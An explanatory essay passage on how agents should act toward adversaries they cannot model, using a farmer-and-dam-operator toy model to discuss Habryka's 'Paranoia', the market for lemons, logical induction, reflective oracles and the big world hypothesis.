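A farmer who can't model the operator may still have an opinion about whether he means her harm, and her best policy depends heavily on that opinion. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, raised the same question about nature in 1950, in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes. He asked whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is a Manichaean devil, which actively opposes order, or an Augustinian one, which is just the absence of order. He thought the difference mattered because an active opponent changes his methods when someone starts to understand them, while disorder does not.

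### What each mistake costs

Suppose the operator has so far released water in one season out of five, and each spring he sends the farmer a note saying whether he will release it this year. A hostile operator sends reassuring notes and floods the low field whenever he sees her using it. An indifferent operator keeps releasing water at the old rate, and his notes say "no release" four times in five, regardless of what he will do. A friendly operator also keeps to the old rate, and his notes are true.

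| | Hostile operator | Indifferent operator | Friendly operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against the worst: always plant high | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go by the average: always plant low | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Be open to him: follow his notes | 0 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

Each policy is best against one kind of operator. She loses 3.2 a season by treating a friend as an enemy, 2 by treating an indifferent operator as an enemy, and 6 by trusting an enemy. Even so, if a stranger must be either a friend or an enemy, she does better on average by following his notes as long as she thinks the chance that he is an enemy is below about 35 per cent.

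Mistaken suspicion also tends to last longer. A farmer who trusts a hostile operator discovers her mistake at the first flood, if she survives it. A farmer who stays uphill has no crop for the operator to flood, so she may never learn that he would have left it alone. *maladaptive mentalizing in the cognitive hierarchy* (2024), a computational psychiatry paper, models agents that read too much strategy into a partner's innocent behaviour. They come to believe that the partner is tricking them, and do worse as a result, but only if they take the partner's actions to be intentional.

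### Sellers who own the inspectors

An enemy who can influence the evidence about himself is a harder problem. In the essay *Paranoia* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that competent adversaries explain many bad decisions by intelligent, well-informed people. He starts from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for lemons.

Suppose a good used car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, while a defective one, a lemon, is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to a buyer. Buyers can't tell them apart. If one car in five is a lemon, the average car is worth 8.8 to a buyer, so owners of good cars can still sell. If two in five are lemons, the average falls to 7.6, and the owners of good cars withdraw. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to 4, so good cars can't be sold even though each is still worth 2 more to a buyer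 than to its owner.

An honest inspection costing 0.5 would solve this, because a buyer who knew a car was good could pay up to 9.5 for it. But Habryka then imagines that the man selling lemons also owns the inspection business and another that certifies inspectors. A buyer who trusts the inspection may now pay 9.5 for a car worth 4. She could look for someone to check the certifier, but the seller could buy that firm too. Habryka thinks nobody has a general solution, and describes three things people do instead, each of which can look insane from the outside.

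People who guard against false information may also shut out true information. Governments, for example, often accept only official figures because many of the people around them have reasons to shade the numbers. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst during the Vietnam War, found what he considered strong evidence that the United States faced about 600,000 opponents, not 250,000. A senior colleague told him that their directorate couldn't use even a reduced figure of 500,000 because it "wasn't official", and a conference with the military settled on 299,000.

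They may also expel anyone they don't trust. In 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants. There were real spies. Soviet messages the government released in 1995 confirmed that Julius Rosenberg, executed in 1953, had run a spy ring. But it is very hard to prove that someone is a spy, and the search harmed many innocent people. Habryka warns that a purge can go so far that only the most competent schemers survive it.

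People facing a hostile opponent may also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose the operator can flood either of the farmer's two fields but not both, and each would otherwise yield 6. If he can predict which one she will plant, she loses every crop. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, she averages 3, and he can't lower that however intelligent he is. Ngo values randomness as one of the few defences that still work against a much cleverer opponent. But the farmer can then no longer choose a field for its soil or anything else she knows about it.

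Habryka's example of unpredictability is Richard Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". Nixon expected this to bring peace talks within days, but the war went on for years. One reader objected that Nixon was making a threat, not coping with false information. Habryka replied that he wasn't very happy with the example either, but that paranoid people usually do all three things at once, so it is hard to find an example of just one.

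### An adversary who knows one's method

The same reader asked why there should be exactly three responses. Habryka answered in *Diagonalization* (2025) with a simple model, in which a stronger agent can predict with little effort everything a weaker one does, including her reactions to his attempts to predict her. He can then treat her like any other part of the environment. He has to learn how she works, use this to predict her, and find something he controls that will reliably make her do what he wants. Expelling him makes it harder for him to learn how she works, erratic behaviour makes her harder to predict, and shutting out information leaves him fewer ways to influence her.

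Habryka calls what the stronger agent does "diagonalizing" against the weaker one, after an argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any list of endless sequences of digits, Cantor could construct another that differs from the *n*th sequence on the list in its *n*th digit, for every *n*, and so can't be on the list. Similarly, an adversary who knows how someone judges evidence can construct a case in which she will judge wrongly. (A commenter pointed out that the term usually applies the other way round, to an agent that defeats a predictor by acting against its prediction.)

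Erratic behaviour backfires against an opponent who really can predict everything, because the opponent may have wanted the erratic act. Another commenter therefore advised anyone facing such an opponent to do as little as possible and stick to established procedures, since con artists often succeed by getting people to break them. Habryka agreed that erratic behaviour would backfire here. He also admits that his model leaves out everyone except the two opponents, although he counts independent auditors and networks of trust among the most effective defences.

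The farmer can do little against such an adversary, as the example of her forecasts shows. Suppose again that the chance of a release is 0.4, so either field is worth 6 without the notes. The sender now wants her to do badly. He knows what the water will do and exactly how she responds to notes, but he can influence her only through the notes.

| Her rule | Every note true | Every note false | Same note every season | Lowest |
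|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the notes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Believe them | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Believe the opposite | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |

No rule that reacts to the notes can guarantee her more than 6, however ingenious it is. The sender can always send the same note, which tells her nothing about the water, and either field is then worth 6. He can usually do better by choosing the note that suits him each season. Let *a* be the chance that she plants low after a note saying "no release", and *b* the chance that she does so after one saying "release". In a dry season he sends whichever note makes her less likely to plant low, and in a wet season the other one, so she averages

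6 − 2.4 · |*a* − *b*|

The more her choice depends on the note, the less she can guarantee herself. Believing the opposite of everything he says is as dangerous as believing it, because both let him choose her field. Distrust doesn't protect people if someone else can steer it. One of Habryka's readers gave the example of cults, which teach their members to distrust all outsiders so that the cult becomes their only source of information.

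The formula also raises a difficulty for Ngo's proposal to let a source influence one's actions according to how much one trusts it. If the farmer has credence *h* that the notes are true, a rule with *a* greater than *b* earns her 6 + 2.4(*a* − *b*)(2*h* − 1) on average. She should follow the notes completely when *h* is above one half and ignore them when it is below. Following them partly is never better than both of these options, at least in a single choice like this one.

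### When it pays not to know

The hostile notes are consistent with the result that free information never hurts an ideal Bayesian acting alone. If the farmer knew that every note was false, she could profit by doing the opposite, but a sender who knew this would start telling the truth, and she would have to change her rule again. In the only stable outcome, the notes give her no useful information, so she gets the same 6 as she would without them. She does worse only if she is wrong about how the sender chooses his notes.

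Information can have negative value for the farmer when other people foresee that she will have it. Suppose the operator would normally leave the river alone, and her low field would yield 10. He could irrevocably commit himself to flooding the field unless she pays him 3, then send her a letter saying so. He would lose some electricity by flooding it, so he would do it only to carry out the threat. If he knows that she reads her letters, he makes the threat, and she pays and keeps 7. She would keep all 10 if he knew that she burned her letters unopened, because he would then have nothing to gain from a threat.

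Once a threatening letter arrives, she should read it, since she keeps 7 by paying and nothing by ignoring it. Her loss comes from his knowing in advance that she would read it. The result about free information doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the world stays the same whether or not she is going to look. Burning letters is also a risky policy. It deters the operator only if he knows about it and believes it, and she might burn an honest flood warning. (The devil's letter in Ngo's thought experiment does its harm differently, by changing the reader.)

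### A clever adversary or another kind of uncertainty

In a comment on *Paranoia*, Ngo argued that paranoia is hard to describe in Bayesian terms, because a Bayesian has no way to represent an adversary who might hurt her in ways she can't model. He also found the maxmin rule inadequate. It doesn't let people easily adjust how paranoid they are, and rules that mix the worst case with the best ignore the outcomes in between. The maxmin rule also doesn't protect anyone against a move she has never thought of.

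Another commenter replied that the market for lemons fits easily into a Bayesian framework. Buyers know that sellers may lie and what they may lie about, so they lower their offers accordingly. Ngo conceded this and called the market for lemons only a marginal example of paranoia. In a central example, the adversary has also tampered with what the victim knows about the adversary's methods. Chess doesn't qualify unless one player has spied on the other's preparations.

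Habryka agreed with most of this, including that nobody can form a full hypothesis about an adversary smarter than themselves. But he thought it was enough to suppose a more intelligent adversary and a very large "attack surface" (the security term for all the ways an attacker can get in), without invoking Knightian uncertainty. Ngo answered that the victim doesn't know what the attack surface is.

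The farmer's case partly supports each of them. If the operator can affect her only through the notes, ignoring them guarantees her 6 however clever he is, and she needs no new theory of uncertainty to see this. But if he can also cut off the spring that waters the high field, and she has never thought of that, she is no longer guaranteed 6, and she can't tell this from her table.

A gap in her list of possibilities also matters more if somebody is looking for it. Suppose the spring fails by chance one season in a hundred. If a farmer who always plants high overlooks this, she loses an average of only 0.06 a season. An enemy who discovered how to stop the spring could do it every season, and she would lose 6 each time. A Bayesian could allow for this by giving the catch-all more weight when she suspects an enemy, but she would need some idea of how many gaps he might find. So Habryka's description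 may be enough to explain why she is in danger, but Ngo complains that she can't use it to work out how much.

Even if she can't judge the sender, she may be able to limit the danger by judging the channel, as a commenter on Ngo's essay suggested. A long letter is more dangerous than a one-word note because it could persuade her to do something she would never otherwise consider, such as selling the farm. She could ask a neighbour to read it and report only "low" or "high". That would keep her own possible losses small but expose the neighbour to whatever the letter says. The arrangement works only if she is right about what else the operator can reach.

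### Recognising a more capable enemy

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show how an agent can go wrong when another agent understands it better than it understands the other. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver considers only simple senders, which either make random offers or start low and give up as little as they can. It doesn't consider that a sender might be predicting the receiver's beliefs.

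A sender of that kind opens with a fairly generous offer. Simple, selfish senders hardly ever do this, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. Refusing can't influence a random sender, so the receiver's best policy is to accept every offer. The sender then cuts his offers sharply and keeps, on average, 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects him to.

The receiver could still notice that something was wrong. A random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.3 or less only about once in 68,000 games. Alon and colleagues therefore add an alarm that compares the other party's behaviour with what the agent expected. When the two don't match, the agent stops acting on its beliefs about him and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers even when accepting them would earn it more. In their simulations, this made the results more equal. They acknowledge that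 a more sophisticated opponent can take the alarm into account, but he then has less freedom to exploit the agent.

Such an alarm shows that the agent's hypotheses are wrong, not that the other party is hostile. A more capable friend would set it off too, just as a good doctor might order a treatment that makes no sense to the patient. To tell friends from enemies, the farmer needs evidence of something that is harder for an enemy to do than for a friend.

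A track record is the most obvious candidate. A patient enemy could send twenty true notes to prepare for a false one, but he would be helping the farmer in the meantime. With a 0.4 chance of a release, each true note is worth 2.4 to her on average, so by the time he sends the false one and ruins a crop worth 6, he has already given her 48. He comes out ahead only if the false note can make her lose far more than the earlier ones were worth, for example if she has come to trust him enough to sell the high field. She can protect herself by not letting the stakes grow faster than the record.

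An enemy may also use other people's money to build a good record. *Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds* (Habryka, 2025) describes this pattern in several large frauds. Someone gains control of other people's resources, spends some of them on looking trustworthy, and uses the trust to gain control of more. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, spent heavily on marketing itself as a safe place for deposits, which brought in more deposits. Habryka's warning signs include a young organisation hiring a public relations agency and a sudden rise in publicity spending. He doubts that any single remedy exists.

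Costly signals work when they cost a liar much more than an honest person. The seller of a good car could promise to pay 7 if it turns out to be a lemon, which would cost him nothing. The seller of a lemon could make the same promise and charge 10, but he would keep only 3 after paying, less than the 4 he could get by selling it as a lemon. The signal fails if the lemon's seller can disappear before anyone claims the money, or if deceiving the buyer is worth more to him than the promise costs. The generous opening offer in the simulations was also a costly signal, but the sender covered its cost with what he took later.

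Shared stakes give the other party a reason to avoid harm. If the operator's own crop grew beside the farmer's in the low field, he would lose it in any flood he caused. But he might have secretly insured or sold it. Shared stakes can also stop deterring harm as a situation gets worse. Habryka points out that someone already facing prison if a fraud collapses has little more to lose by making it bigger, so he may keep deceiving the people whose money he holds as the losses grow.

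The farmer could also run small, reversible tests. Relying on a note, she might plant a single row by the river, and use more of the field only if the row survives. This limits what she can lose while she learns, but it shows only how the operator behaves when little is at stake, and a patient enemy would spare the row and wait until she had planted the whole field.

She can make waiting less useful to him by hiding which occasions are tests. For instance, she could toss a coin each spring to decide whether to walk to the dam and check his note before planting. He can't save his lies for the seasons when she doesn't check, because he can't predict the coin. This works only if the walk lets her see what he intends, and if he can't change the note once he sees her coming.

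Evidence from before the other party had any reason to deceive the farmer is harder to fake, because an enemy can behave well from now on but can't change what he did then. A reader of *Paranoia* gave the example of a dictator who surrounds himself with people he knew before he took power, when they had little reason to lie to him. The farmer could likewise ask how the operator treated people downstream before he knew anyone was watching. The operator may be able to alter the records, though, and a man who was harmless when he had nothing to gain may not be harmless now.

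## Does the unmodelled part shrink as the agent grows?

A farmer who could think a million times faster might work out the operator's rules, and then she would no longer need to treat him specially. If enough computing power would let an agent model every such part of the world, advice on acting toward what it can't model applies only to agents that think as slowly as people. But every theory of agency has to deal with any parts that an agent can't model however much it can compute. In the comments on his 2026 essay, Ngo argued about this with someone who works on agent foundations.

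### What has to grow

The commenter distinguished two meanings of "bounded rationality": having any limits on computation, and relying on tricks that help only below some level of ability. The commenter's example of such a trick was consulting Tarot cards. Nobody can show that the cards wouldn't help a person with limited time predict her life better, but they are unlikely to help a superintelligence. Computational complexity theory already treats limits in general with clean mathematics. The commenter expected no such theory of the tricks that suit a cell or a human, and thought the devil's letter was mostly a problem for minds as limited as ours.

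Ngo answered that a superintelligence is a bounded agent too, and might find some use for "12-dimensional planet-sized Tarot cards". Most mathematical work on agents gives one agent more and more computing power while the rest of the world stays the same. He would rather let all agents grow together, which keeps their relative power about the same, because other agents are the most interesting part of most environments.

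A cipher shows what difference this makes. Suppose the operator chooses his releases with an encryption program whose secret key is 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A farmer with a fast enough computer could try them all against her records and, with enough seasons recorded, identify the right one. If her computer then becomes a thousand times faster, the operator can make the search take as long as before by adding ten bits to the key, which takes him almost no extra work. So more computing power helps her only if he doesn't lengthen the key to match. This assumes she has no quicker way to break the cipher than trying every key. Cryptographers rely on assumptions like this, but nobody has proved them.

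### Beliefs as market prices

The commenter's main example of a clean theory for limited agents was logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to handle uncertainty that more thinking could remove. Someone may be unsure what a computer will print because she doesn't know its input, and then she has to go and look. But she may also know the program and the input and not have had time to work out the answer. The rules of probability don't allow for this second kind of uncertainty, because they require certainty about every logical truth.

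She can't avoid the problem by starting with rough credences and updating on each theorem as she proves it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable set of credences is consistent with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory. Her prior therefore leaves out the truth from the start, and her credences can swing wildly as she proves more theorems.

In a shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe their solution as a market with these parts:

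- Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's credence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share.
- A theorem prover slowly publishes the statements it has proved.
- A trader is a program that looks at each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. It has to be fast, in the sense that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
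- A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can exploit it. This requirement is weaker than the one in the old betting argument, which put no limit on what the bookmaker could work out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

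One can derive most of the reasoner's good properties by imagining a trader who would profit if they failed. If the price of some statement kept swinging between 0.30 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, so every price must eventually settle. If statements priced at 0.30 turned out to be true 80 per cent of the time, a trader could buy them all and gain an average of 0.50 on each. The reasoner must therefore become calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the statements it prices at 0.30 are true. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

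Calibration is less reliable when proofs arrive slowly. A trader with limited funds may wait a long time to learn whether its earlier bets won. Meanwhile, the share of true statements among those priced at 0.30 can move away from 30 per cent, though it must keep returning.

The theory also guarantees almost nothing by any particular date. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because nobody can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources, that as far as they can prove it converges slowly, and that it doesn't decide what to do or even what to think about. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The farmer, who has to plant this spring, can't use it.

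### Calibrated but outmatched

The commenter thought that logical induction also weakens the example of the devil's letter. A malevolent superintelligence could predictably make people miscalibrated about plain matters of fact, but not a logical inductor in the limit. Ngo asked whether the claim would still hold if the superintelligence also kept growing. The commenter said yes, and sketched an argument that gives the market observed facts as well as theorems, then applies the reasoning that works for the digits of π. The idea seems to be that a cleverer opponent can make the facts harder to predict, but can't make a price of 0.30 persistently wrong without letting some simple trader profit.

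This argument comes from a comment thread, and nobody there proved it. The commenter conceded that the modified reasoner wouldn't be computable and that it was less clear how it would handle statements about itself. Even if the claim is true, it would still leave a good deal of the operator unmodelled, because calibration is a modest achievement.

If the operator releases water one season in five, a farmer who always puts the probability of a release at 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. She plants the low field and averages 8. A farmer who knows each spring whether the water will come is also perfectly calibrated, but averages 9.2. Knowing the operator's rule accounts for the whole difference of 1.2, yet calibration doesn't distinguish the two farmers.

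A hostile operator who can see her credence could do worse by releasing water whenever it is below one half. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when a mathematical statement is self-defeating in this way, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it approaches one half and keeps moving slightly above and below it. If the same holds for the operator, water will come in about half of all seasons, and her credence will match that frequency. Ngo's essay mentions such a case, in which something outside an agent watches its beliefs and tries to make them false, leaving the agent stuck at 50 per cent. The farmer would stay uphill and earn 6, the same as if she had never thought about the operator.

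But a credence she can trust to be calibrated would help her, because it turns ambiguity into risk, and people find it much easier to decide what to do about risk. If the commenter's argument holds, enough computing power would eventually give her such credences about parts of the world she still couldn't predict. Whether those parts still count as unmodelled depends partly on how the word is defined, and some of the disagreement with Ngo may be about that definition.

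The numbers would have to cover the results of each action, which is harder. Ngo noted that logical inductors cannot take actions. The commenter suggested adding this ability by having the agent try every action with at least some small probability, so that it can learn what happens. This is similar to the remedy that failed for the would-be security guard.

### Two agents that model each other

If the farmer tries to predict the operator by simulating his reasoning, and his reasoning includes simulating hers, neither calculation ever finishes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why a Bayesian can't solve this problem by listing more rules that the other person could be following.

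Suppose the farmer considers only two hypotheses, that the operator releases water every season or that he never does, and gives them even odds. Her best plan is to plant high in the first season and, if it is dry, to plant low from then on. The operator would like to flood her crop, but he loses electricity when he releases water. He also considers only two hypotheses, that she always plants high or that she always plants low. He sees her plant high, concludes that she always will, and saves his water. In the second season she plants low, which he had given a probability of zero.

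Suppose someone adds her actual plan to his list. His best response may be to hold the water back in the first season and release it in the second, and that plan isn't on her list. If she adds it, her best plan changes and may no longer be on his list. Adding a plan to one list can leave the other incomplete, so from the start the lists have to include the best plans of agents who use those same lists.

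The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that some limits on mutual prediction don't depend on computing power. He treated anything that predicts, observes or remembers as a device that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions, and asked when it is certain to be right. Suppose the farmer and the operator can each be asked any question about the other's answer, whatever the other is asked. She is asked "Will he answer yes?" and he is asked "Will she answer no?" She is right when their answers match, and he is right when they differ. Exactly one of them is right, so they can't both be infallible about each other.

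The proof allows one of them to predict the other perfectly. It also covers only predictions made with certainty, and both might settle for probabilities. But on this pair of questions their chances of being right always add up to one, even if both become a thousand times more intelligent, so if she gets better, he gets worse. This is the clearest support for Ngo's suggestion that relative power matters, although it applies only to questions on which one person's success is the other's failure.

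### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Probabilities do offer a way out of the loop. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can answer. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy. Each can answer questions about the machines below it, but not about machines that use the oracle itself. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program can ask whether the probability that another program will output 1 is greater than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

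Suppose again that the farmer has two fields, east and west, each worth 6, and that the operator can flood one of them. His program queries the oracle on whether she is more likely than not to plant east, then floods east if the answer is yes and west otherwise. Her program queries the oracle on whether he is more likely than not to flood east, then plants west if the answer is yes and east otherwise. If she were more likely than not to plant east, he would certainly flood it, so she would certainly plant west, which is a contradiction. Every other case fails in the same way unless both probabilities are exactly one half. The oracle then answers both queries with a coin toss, and she averages 3.

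This restores realizability, because a program that consults the oracle can represent other programs that do the same. Later researchers used the oracle to construct a class of environments that includes Bayesian agents reasoning about the whole class. If an agent gives the true environment some probability, its predictions converge to the truth, even if the environment contains other learners that keep changing.

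Nobody could build an agent with a reflective oracle. Demski and Garrabrant object that such agents need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their own beliefs, which an agent smaller than its world cannot know.

Ngo objects that the oracle dodges the hard part of the problem, and the commenter agrees that it doesn't explain how players approach an equilibrium. Suppose the farmer and a neighbour want to meet at one of two markets. An oracle that predicts both will go to the east market is consistent, and so is one that predicts the west market. Whichever oracle they share already determines where they meet, but real neighbours have to settle on a market somehow.

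The commenter suggested looking instead at players who learn from regret. After each round, such a player shifts toward the actions that would have done better against what the others did. If every player uses a suitable rule of this kind, the long-run pattern of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player who is told her own part would gain by departing from it. The players don't need an oracle or a model of one another. But the result applies to averages over many rounds, and the pattern may be bad for all of them.

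### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues take the oracle approach further by no longer separating the agent from its environment. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, using hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent. Simpler universes get more weight, as in AIXI. To let an agent reason about others of its own kind, they define a "reflective universal inductor", a weighted mixture of all the universes that certain programs could generate, where the programs can query the mixture's own predictions. They prove that such a mixture exists, which wasn't obvious because the definition is circular.

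They list the new mixture's drawbacks as well as its benefits. One benefit is that it leaves out programs that never finish running, to which reflective oracles can assign made-up outputs. But every agent that uses the mixture has to start from the same prior, and each can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead because it may ask only a limited number of questions per action. The mixture is also uncomputable. So the result establishes that agents can model one another without contradiction, and that mutual modelling doesn't in itself force either agent to leave the other out, but it doesn't show that an agent with a finite computer can do this.

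One of their ideas may matter more to small agents than the oracle does. If the operator reasons much as the farmer does, a universe containing both has a short description, because the same code can be used for both. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe each of them separately, but only 50 more bits to describe the second once the first has been described. The shared description then takes 1,050 bits instead of 2,000, which multiplies its prior weight by 2⁹⁵⁰. An agent that thinks this way treats its own choices as evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

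She could therefore predict someone like herself with hardly any extra memory by asking what she would do in his place. This is an exception to the rule that a small agent can't hold a model of its equals. The method is least useful for predicting an agent much more intelligent than oneself, which is Ngo's leading example.

### A world that is always bigger

Agents may also face limits that have nothing to do with opponents. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. If so, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution to its problem, and should keep adapting instead.

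Suppose the operator's rate of release alternates between 0.1 for twenty seasons and 0.7 for the next twenty. A farmer who remembers only the overall average of 0.4 gets 6 a season from either field. One who goes by recent results, and takes five seasons to notice each change, averages 6.75. One with enough memory to learn the forty-season cycle averages 7.5, and can stop learning once she knows it. On the big world hypothesis, there is always some longer cycle that is too long for her to remember, so any agent, however large, will need to rely on recent results somewhere.

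In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to derive this from the fact that the agent is part of its world. Their world can run any computer program, and each small patch of it changes by the same rule, based only on nearby patches. One example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such a world, with inputs, outputs and an internal state.

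A finite region has finitely many states, so there is behaviour it can't produce. For instance, an agent with ten bits of memory and an unchanging input must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. More memory raises this limit but doesn't remove it. This is proved, but it doesn't show that the agent misses anything it needs, since a farmer on the high field harvests 6 for ever with no memory.

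To connect capacity with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues define a goal they call interactivity. Let K(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*, and let K(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest one that does so when given *y*. An agent's interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(next T steps) − K(next T steps | past)

Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complicated but the past makes it predictable. It is close to zero for an agent that always plants high, because that behaviour is simple, and for one that chooses by coin toss, because the past doesn't help predict its choices. The paper's main theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows in proportion to its capacity, and that an agent pursuing interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

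The second part of the theorem follows largely from Lewandowski and colleagues' definitions. In the proof, any change of internal state counts as learning, so an agent that repeatedly plays back a stored list of a thousand coin tosses would score about 1,000, although it never finds out anything new. In the version they use in practice, the score is the drop in prediction error that learning brings, so it is zero for a predictor that has stopped learning. They say the claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting is speculative. Someone who wants a good harvest and doesn't value interactivity for itself has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.

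In their experiments, the agent sees only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One network looks ten steps ahead and is trained to choose actions that a simple linear predictor can't forecast yet but could learn to. Networks with a standard nonlinear design soon failed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Purely linear networks continued to work, and their actions formed a slowly changing wave. Making them wider helped a little, and making them deeper, up to four layers, helped a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that training through ten steps and four layers is like training a network forty layers deep, so instability may explain part of the difference. Because the experiment includes no outside world, it is evidence that continual learning is hard for some networks, but not that the world outgrows them.

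### Letting both sides grow

The farmer's prospects depend on how the operator responds as she becomes more powerful. Suppose his computing power stays ten times hers as both grow without limit.

| Operator | Her average in the long run | With perfect prediction | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to one computable rule, with water one season in five | Rises from 8 to 9.2 | 9.2 | Proved, if his rule is on her list and she sees every release |
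| Floods whichever of two fields he expects her to plant | 3 | 6 | Proved for players who can each choose at random |
| Uses a cipher and lengthens the key as she grows, with water one season in five | 8 | 9.2 | Assumes that the cipher has no shortcut |

The unmodelled part vanishes in the first row and stays the same size in the others. A coin toss is enough to explain the second row. The commenter conceded that someone might dislike the equilibria that calibrated agents reach, but thought any guarantee at all was valuable. In the third row, she has a reliable probability that she cannot improve on, although the operator may be indifferent to her crop.

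Most agents that people deal with fall between these cases, with interests that partly conflict and partly agree. Another of Ngo's commenters doubted that rationality has a simple theory in such games, because the complexity of conflict may have no limit. A theorem about the farmer's shortfall, the difference between the last two averages, would settle the question if it covered a broad class of operators with mixed motives and held the ratio of computing power fixed as both sides grew. If the shortfall went to zero, the holes in an agent's hypotheses would be a feature of small agents, and the earlier commenter's approach would be enough for large ones. If it stayed above some positive amount even against operators who gain nothing from her losses, Ngo would be right that the holes persist at every scale. The theorem would also have to give a rate of convergence, since a farmer has a limited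 number of seasons.
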